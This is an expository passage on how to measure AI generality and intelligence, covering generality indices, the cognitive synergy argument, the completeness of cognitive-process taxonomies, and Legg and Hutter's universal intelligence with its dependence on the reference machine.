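Predicting a system's level on a new test requires some systems with scores on both that test and the familiar ones. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to relate scores on ordinary benchmarks to performance as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in many steps. They then used GPT-4's benchmark scores to predict its performance as an agent with good accuracy. They estimate that 10 to 20 carefully chosen models are enough to fit such a relationship. A process-based index could use the same approach to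 narrow the range of likely levels for processes it tests only occasionally. The method can't help with a process on which every available system fails, and the relationship may not hold for a new type of system.

### How general a single system is

A common factor describes a group of systems, so it doesn't measure how general any one of them is. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two imaginary systems that both average 0.8 across five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, and the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first seems more general, and the simplest way to express this is that its scores vary less.

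Low variation in scores across tasks is a poor definition of generality when some tasks are harder than others. A good all-round system should do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so its scores will vary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if it can't do anything harder.

They first plot the share of tasks that a system completes, ψ(h), at each level of difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve:

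Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then measure how far the system's successes are from this ideal, in which it completes everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond. They call the result spread, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The three systems below all have a capability of 5:

| System | Spread | Generality | On a scale from −1 to 1 |
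|---|---|---|---|
| Completes everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Completes half the tasks at every level | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and completes everything harder | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

If a system is fully general in this sense, one success is very informative. If it completes a task of difficulty 5, for example, it can also complete every easier task. This is a property of the individual system, so it doesn't depend on which other systems exist.

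Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could find the next letter in series such as a, c, e, g. Two of the programs did very well overall. Both looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They solved some difficult series of that type but missed easy ones that followed another rule, so their generality was lower than most people's.

The measure can also detect generality when the results have no strong common factor. In results from 496 people who attempted 23 mazes, no factor explained more than about 12% of the variation. The average generality was still 0.31 on the scale from −1 to 1, and some people's generality was far higher.

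Its main weakness is that it needs a scale of difficulty, and different scales can give different answers. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers from their measurements. With one definition of a difficult flower, more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). With another, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program ranked as the most general. The problem gets worse when tasks test different processes, because the tester has to decide how many words someone must remember for a memory test to be as difficult as solving a given equation. The demand levels that researchers have written for existing benchmark questions might help, but a level 3 for memory is not necessarily as hard as a level 3 for reasoning.

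The measure also covers only the tasks in the test, so a system could be fully general across a thousand mathematics problems and still be unable to recognise a face.

### The case that partial progress can't be measured

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that a system partway to general intelligence might not do better on any test. Averages, factors and measures of generality all assume that it will do better on at least one. Goertzel and Wigmore were then developing OpenCog, a design for a general AI system that combines several types of memory and learning.

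Their argument starts from the idea that general intelligence comes from components working together, which they call cognitive synergy. They imagine a system that needs ten components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can do almost nothing.

Synergy alone wouldn't make progress unmeasurable, because even an impaired system might beat everything else available. So they also assume that, for any given task, a developer could build a much simpler program that performs better than six of the ten components working without the other four. They think this is reasonable because a component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible and complicated than one built for a single job. They report that fitting a process tightly into OpenCog took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. They call the two assumptions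 together "tricky cognitive synergy".

If both are true, a specialised program will do better on any test than a partly finished general system, and scores, whether high or low, would be poor evidence of how much progress has been made. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers of general AI shouldn't worry too much about impressive results along the way, since a partly finished system, like two-thirds of a brain, may not be much use.

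They present the argument as tentative and qualitative. They have no real list of ten components, and they expect that there are several routes to general intelligence. They also deny that they want to avoid tests of their own system, and say they would be delighted if someone found a good measure.

But the argument makes it hard to judge a project, because a team with eight of the ten components and a team with a hopeless design could both have almost nothing to show. In an email discussion that Goertzel posted below the essay, Russell Wallace proposed a compound test of many different tasks, because a specialised program could pass one test but not all of them. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tasks were weighted, which is true but a smaller problem than having no measure.

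The progress of language models is the best evidence against the argument. Goertzel and Wigmore thought a specialised program might pass some tests without much general ability, such as answering questions about a story or learning an unfamiliar video game. General-purpose models now do well on both kinds of test, including GPT-5 on reading and GPT-6 Astra on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains while memory storage stayed at zero. If general intelligence worked like the ten-component example, a system with such a large gap should struggle at nearly everything and lose to specialised programs on every test. But general-purpose models have replaced many of the separate programs that researchers used to build for reading, translation and coding.

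Defenders of the hypothesis can still reply that the ten domains describe results, and that nobody has shown they correspond to components inside a system. A zero for memory storage therefore doesn't establish that a component is missing, and developers don't assemble language models from ten parts. The hypothesis also applies only to intelligence under limited computing resources, and developers have trained recent models with enormous computing power. Defenders could add, as Chollet might, that broad scores partly reflect broad training data. On that view, language models are collections of specialised skills, and their scores don't show how close anyone is to general intelligence.

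These replies protect the hypothesis but make it hard to test. If neither broad success nor failure on tests counts as evidence, its defenders need to say what would.

A weaker version of the argument, which is much easier to defend, is that partial progress can be measured but equal rises in the score may not bring equal gains in what a system can do. Suppose a system has full marks for nine processes and zero for the tenth. If it then gets full marks for the tenth, its average rises only from 90% to 100%, but it can now complete the tasks that need all ten, which it always failed before. If long projects are tasks of this kind, a small rise near the top of the scale could have larger practical effects than a big rise lower down.

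### What failure and success can show

If human-like generality means matching a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive processes, a system that fails on any one of them doesn't have it. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so it falls short of the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set, whatever its other nine scores are. Its 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics isn't enough to show that it meets the standard, and neither would full marks on any nine of the ten domains be.

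A failure supports this conclusion only if it comes from the process being tested. For example, a tester who saw only Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 might have blamed its reasoning when the problem was keeping track of earlier work. The system may also have a substitute for the process, such as a notes file.

The process must also be necessary for the ability being claimed. Lasting memory is necessary for the full range of human abilities, but people with severe amnesia show that some forms of intelligence don't require it. A failure on memory therefore counts against the claim that a system can do everything an educated adult can do, but much less against the claim that it is intelligent at all.

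Because tests are imperfect, both kinds of result change probabilities instead of settling the matter. Suppose that someone gives a system a 20% chance of having human-like generality. A memory test passes 98% of systems that have it and 60% of systems that don't. If the system fails, the chance drops to

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1%

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

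The numbers are invented, but the imbalance between the two results will appear whenever a test is easy for general systems and many other systems can pass it too.

Several passes are stronger evidence than one if the tests are different enough. After three passes on unrelated tests with the same pass rates, the chance would be about 52%. If the three tests measured the same thing, so that any system that passed one would pass the others, the chance would stay at 29%. For a language model, tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics are closer to the second case, because the model can learn all three from text. A pass on a test that most otherwise strong systems fail would be better evidence than several more passes on tests like these.

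## What a complete set of processes would require

Nobody has a complete list of cognitive processes, which we would need to work out what share of intelligence a set of tests covers. Such a list would have to meet six requirements, each of which rules out some lists that otherwise look reasonable.

### The six requirements

The list needs a criterion for what counts as relevant to intelligence. Without one, readers can't tell whether a missing process was overlooked or deliberately left out. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, counted motivation, emotion and dreaming as parts of cognition, but neither of the two ten-part lists has a category for dreaming. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a process would be relevant if losing it made some goals harder to achieve. But losing the use of one's legs would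 do the same, so this criterion must also distinguish mind from body.

Coverage means that the processes on the list can together carry out every task in scope. If a task needs something else, a system could score perfectly on every process and still fail the task. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A list could do it with the single entry "doing whatever the task requires", or with a separate entry for every task, but neither list would explain anything.

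The list therefore also needs a stated level of detail, and nothing should appear on it twice at that level. Burnell and colleagues put understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, learning programming languages under learning, and knowledge of coding under memory. These are different abilities, but a system that had seen very little code would do badly at all four, so averaging scores across the faculties would count the same gap four times.

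The same list has to apply to machines and people, and a list drawn only from human abilities would leave out some of the ways machines perceive. AI systems can take in text directly, without eyes or fingertips, which people cannot do. Burnell and colleagues include this ability, and they ask that a system understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They also acknowledge that some systems can perceive with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

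A complete set would also need a rule for how processes combine. Someone might be good at listening, remembering, translating and speaking but unable to do all four at once, as a simultaneous interpreter must. A list of the separate abilities wouldn't predict this failure.

Finally, combining the scores for each process into a single total requires weights. If the tasks in scope have agreed weights, the weight of a process can be based on how many tasks need it and how much performance on them suffers without it. Otherwise the weights are a separate judgement, and two people with the same complete list of processes could still disagree about which system is more intelligent.

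### Finding processes in test scores

CHC theory rests on more data than any rival list of cognitive abilities. But it is based on factor analysis, which misses abilities that nobody tests or that don't vary between people, and the number of factors need not match the number of processes.

Suppose the mind had only three processes, A, B and C, and people's strengths in them were unrelated. One test uses A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Each score is the sum of the two strengths. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so they correlate at 0.5. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test explains these correlations perfectly, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A psychologist who saw only the scores might report one general ability, although there are three processes and none is used in every test.

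The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916, using dice to produce scores that seemed to share a general factor. Kovacs and Conway developed a modern version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They added that executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, are used in far more tests than specialised ones, such as mentally rotating a shape. Poor control of attention therefore limits performance on many tests.

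In the model, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each type of demand. If someone's visual processing is good enough 90% of the time and their attention 50% of the time, they solve 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the problems, and even perfect visual processing would only raise that to 50%.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggest that abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. After years of this, people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, even though the two have no common cause.

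A real general ability, overlapping processes and mutualism can all produce the positive manifold, so the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The answer affects whether g belongs on the list. If g is a real ability, it is probably the most important entry. If it comes from overlap, adding it to a list that already includes executive processes would count those processes twice.

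Psychologists have also criticised CHC theory. It merges the work of Horn, who rejected a general factor, with that of Carroll, who defended one. Canivez and Youngstrom argued in 2019 that tests built on the theory report more factors than their data support, and that many scores for broad abilities add little reliable information beyond the general factor. Defenders can point to evidence other than correlations. For example, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up until much later, which is a good reason to treat the two as separate abilities.

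The list of broad abilities has also changed. In 2018 Schneider and McGrew split one of them, long-term storage and retrieval, into two. With the older list and equal weights, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

### Finding processes in a theory of the mind

Newell complained in 1973 that psychologists were studying one phenomenon at a time, and that their results didn't add up to an account of the mind. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he wrote that a complete theory would have to explain how a mind behaves flexibly, operates in real time, copes with a detailed and changing world, and uses language and abstractions. It would also have to explain how a mind learns, develops, acts independently within a society and is aware of itself.

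These are useful tests of coverage, but they describe achievements rather than the processes behind them. Newell also required a theory to describe a mind that neurons could implement, that could grow from an embryo and that could have evolved. Those are sensible demands on a theory of people, but a machine doesn't have to meet them. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere turned Newell's criteria into a twelve-part test and graded two theories on it, neither of which did well on all twelve parts.

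The Common Model of Cognition comes closer to a list. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published it in 2017, drawing on three computer models of the mind that they and others had developed over decades. It has five main components: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and a long-term memory for skills. Roughly every 50 milliseconds, the memory for skills selects an action that fits the current contents of working memory.

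For example, when someone adds 47 and 38, the digits they see enter working memory. A learned rule prompts a search of memory for facts, which returns 7 + 8 = 15. Another rule keeps the 5 and carries the 1. The cycle repeats for the tens, and then motor control writes 85. Planning and reasoning consist of many such cycles, so they aren't separate components. The model therefore avoids much of the double counting in longer lists, and it specifies how its parts work together.

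Laird and colleagues acknowledged, however, that their model did not yet cover metacognition, emotion, mental imagery or what social cognition requires. They also meant it to describe human-like minds. A language model, by contrast, stores facts and skills in the same numerical weights, so a tester can't examine memory for facts and memory for skills separately. The tester could still check whether the language model knows facts and has skills, but that would again measure functions rather than components.

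Any list of cognitive processes assumes that words such as "memory" and "attention" pick out real processes. Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute this assumption in the debate about cognitive ontology. The categories have changed before. Many psychologists in the early 1970s described short-term memory as a single store. In 1974 Baddeley and Hitch replaced it with a three-part working memory, and Baddeley added a fourth part in 2000. Brain imaging makes the assumption harder to defend, because the same region is often active in very different tasks.

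Some categories also fail as descriptions of behaviour. In 2019 Eisenberg and colleagues gave about 500 people many of the tasks and questionnaires that psychologists use to measure self-regulation. The task results had little relationship to the questionnaire answers. The questionnaires modestly predicted some real-world outcomes, while the tasks mostly did not. An index with an entry for self-regulation could therefore score the same person quite differently depending on which type of measure its makers chose.

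Reformers such as Russell Poldrack, one of Eisenberg's co-authors, want to use such data to revise the categories. Others defend the existing ones as useful summaries of what people can do, whether or not each corresponds to a mechanism in the brain. That defence is enough for an index of functions if different tests of the same function agree. Eisenberg's results show that researchers have to check this agreement for each entry.

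### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter avoid the problem of choosing processes by starting from environments. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

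They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of an environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
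- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.

The limit on total reward also determines how much early success counts. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) compares an agent that earns an average of half a point a turn with one that earns nothing for 100 turns and then one point a turn for thousands more. The second agent moves ahead after turn 200, so which agent is better depends on how long the tester waits. With a limit on the total, each environment has to set its own distribution of rewards over time, so the tester doesn't need to choose a cut-off.

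Simple environments get more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average when simple environments count for more.

Here is the calculation for three environments, with invented complexities and rewards. In the alternating game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, it can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one.

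| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slide game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.275 | 0.031 |

The learner's total is 0.8 / 4 + 0.6 / 8 = 0.275, almost nine times the chess program's, even though it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program.

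The formula covers every computable environment without naming any cognitive process. Memory and planning still affect the score. An agent that ignores its own past actions can't learn to alternate. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom of the slide, even though climbing and sliding earns over five times as much as resting for the same two turns. A longer history or more foresight generally raises an agent's total, but no one can tell from the total of 0.275 whether the learner lost points because it forgot or because it failed to plan.

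### Approximating the measure

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program for each environment μ. Finding the shortest program requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating K by generating programs at random and using each as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often. The C-test, which did calculate complexity, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to handle a single 15-symbol program.

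Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction for random numbers. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a turn. One bit at the start of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested six types of agent. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they expected. Random choice scored lowest, and an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action scored next lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, did better, and the most sophisticated agent, MC-AIXI, scored highest. But MC-AIXI learns slowly, and it did worse relative to the others in shorter trials. Even with a fixed set of environments, the ranking can depend on how long each trial lasts.

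### The choice of reference machine

The same environment can have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog to environments built on logical rules.

Suppose that a machine had a built-in command for chess, which reduced the complexity of chess to 1 bit, while the alternating game took 4 bits and the slide game 5. With the same agents and rewards as in the three-environment example, the learner's score would fall to 0.8 / 16 + 0.6 / 32 ≈ 0.07 and the chess program's would rise to 0.5, putting the chess program far ahead.

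A theorem limits how much an environment's complexity can depend on the machine. If a 20-bit translator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs, switching to the new machine adds at most 20 bits to any environment's complexity. But adding 20 bits can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's universal intelligence score. It considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. The proof constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that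 starts differently scores at least 0.999. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, also gets close to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

Hutter co-wrote the original definition of the measure. He and Leike later concluded that its scores are entirely subjective without a natural choice of machine, and nobody has found one. Requiring the test machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine.

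Their examples use deliberately strange machines, so they don't prove that ordinary machines would give very different results. Legg and Veness got similar results after making small changes to their own machine, but they tried only one basic design. The measure that Legg and Hutter hoped would be absolute is therefore also relative, but to a machine instead of a group of people.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different objection, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance on those below 100 almost completely determines the score. In the random sample that Legg and Veness generated, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. The measure formally covers everything, but it gives very little weight to most of what people want to know about an AI system. An agent could fail at law, medicine and every other complicated human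 activity with very little effect on its total.

### From tasks back to processes

The definition of universal intelligence uses environments but doesn't identify cognitive processes. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) suggests how to get from environments to processes by combining tasks and splitting them up.

A tester combines two tasks by tossing a biased coin before each trial to decide which one to set. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it. One task covers another if adding the second to the mixture doesn't make it harder to find a method that works perfectly. For example, a general method for adding numbers also works for sums that start with zero, so addition covers them. The reverse isn't true, because someone could do every sum of the form 0 + x by repeating x.

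If a few tasks covered most others, a short list could have wide coverage. The methods for doing those tasks would be good candidates for processes, whatever psychologists called them. Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether one task could be useful for all others, as a general intelligence would be. He suggests that the best method for very broad tasks may be a general procedure that searches for methods.

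Splitting tasks up is less helpful, because there may be no natural place to stop. Addition divides into sums with and without carrying, then into smaller groups, down to single sums such as 1 + 5 that someone can memorise. Removing the sums that start with zero leaves the rest of addition just as difficult. The tasks alone therefore can't determine how detailed a list of processes should be.

| Requirement | Test scores (CHC theory) | Theory of the mind (Common Model) | Universal intelligence |
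|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Mental abilities that differ between people | What human-like thought requires | Whatever earns reward |
| Coverage | Only what the tests require | Gaps, including emotion and metacognition | Every computable environment |
| No double counting | Broad abilities overlap | Few components, with separate roles | No processes to count |
| Machines and people | Depends on the people tested | Human-like minds only | Any agent |
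| Combination | Correlations, but no account of how a task gets done | Components interact in a repeated cycle | Adds up rewards, not processes |
| Weights | Can come from correlations with g | None | Depend on the reference machine |

### Can any set be complete?

In one sense, a complete set already exists. Given enough time and memory, the eight instructions of the programming language BF can carry out any computation, so they cover every task in scope if all those tasks are computable. But an index based on these instructions would give every laptop full marks, because any laptop can perform all eight. It would not measure the ability to find the right program for a task, which is what makes the task hard.

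The case for completeness in principle therefore depends on finding an equally complete set at a more informative level. Legg and Hutter argue that no well-defined measure could be broader than theirs, because every known model of computation can compute the same things. If they are right, the range of tasks has a definite limit, and a small group of tasks might cover the rest. Nobody has found such a group, and finding one wouldn't determine how much weight each task should get.

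The opposite view is that no list can ever be complete. There are strong reasons to doubt that any list will be final, though they don't rule out covering the tasks that exist now. Burnell and colleagues think it certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit neatly into their taxonomy, and likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines. New tasks also appear, such as controlling a computer with a mouse and keyboard, which their taxonomy includes but no psychologist could have listed in 1900.

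Completeness relative to a stated scope is a more realistic aim. Chollet's measure of intelligence also requires a stated scope of tasks. Once the makers of an index specify the tasks, the date, the kinds of system and the level of detail, people can check whether anything is missing. The weights still depend on the index's purpose, which its makers can also state.

To check coverage, testers could draw tasks at random from the scope and have experts write down in advance which processes each one needs. If a system does well on all of those processes but fails the task, something may be missing from the list or from the rule for combining them. If 1% of the tasks in scope would expose a gap, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Testers who found no such failure in 300 tasks could therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%,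 provided that their tests of each process were accurate and the systems were strong enough to reveal a gap. A result for office work in 2026 wouldn't apply to nursing, or to office work ten years later.
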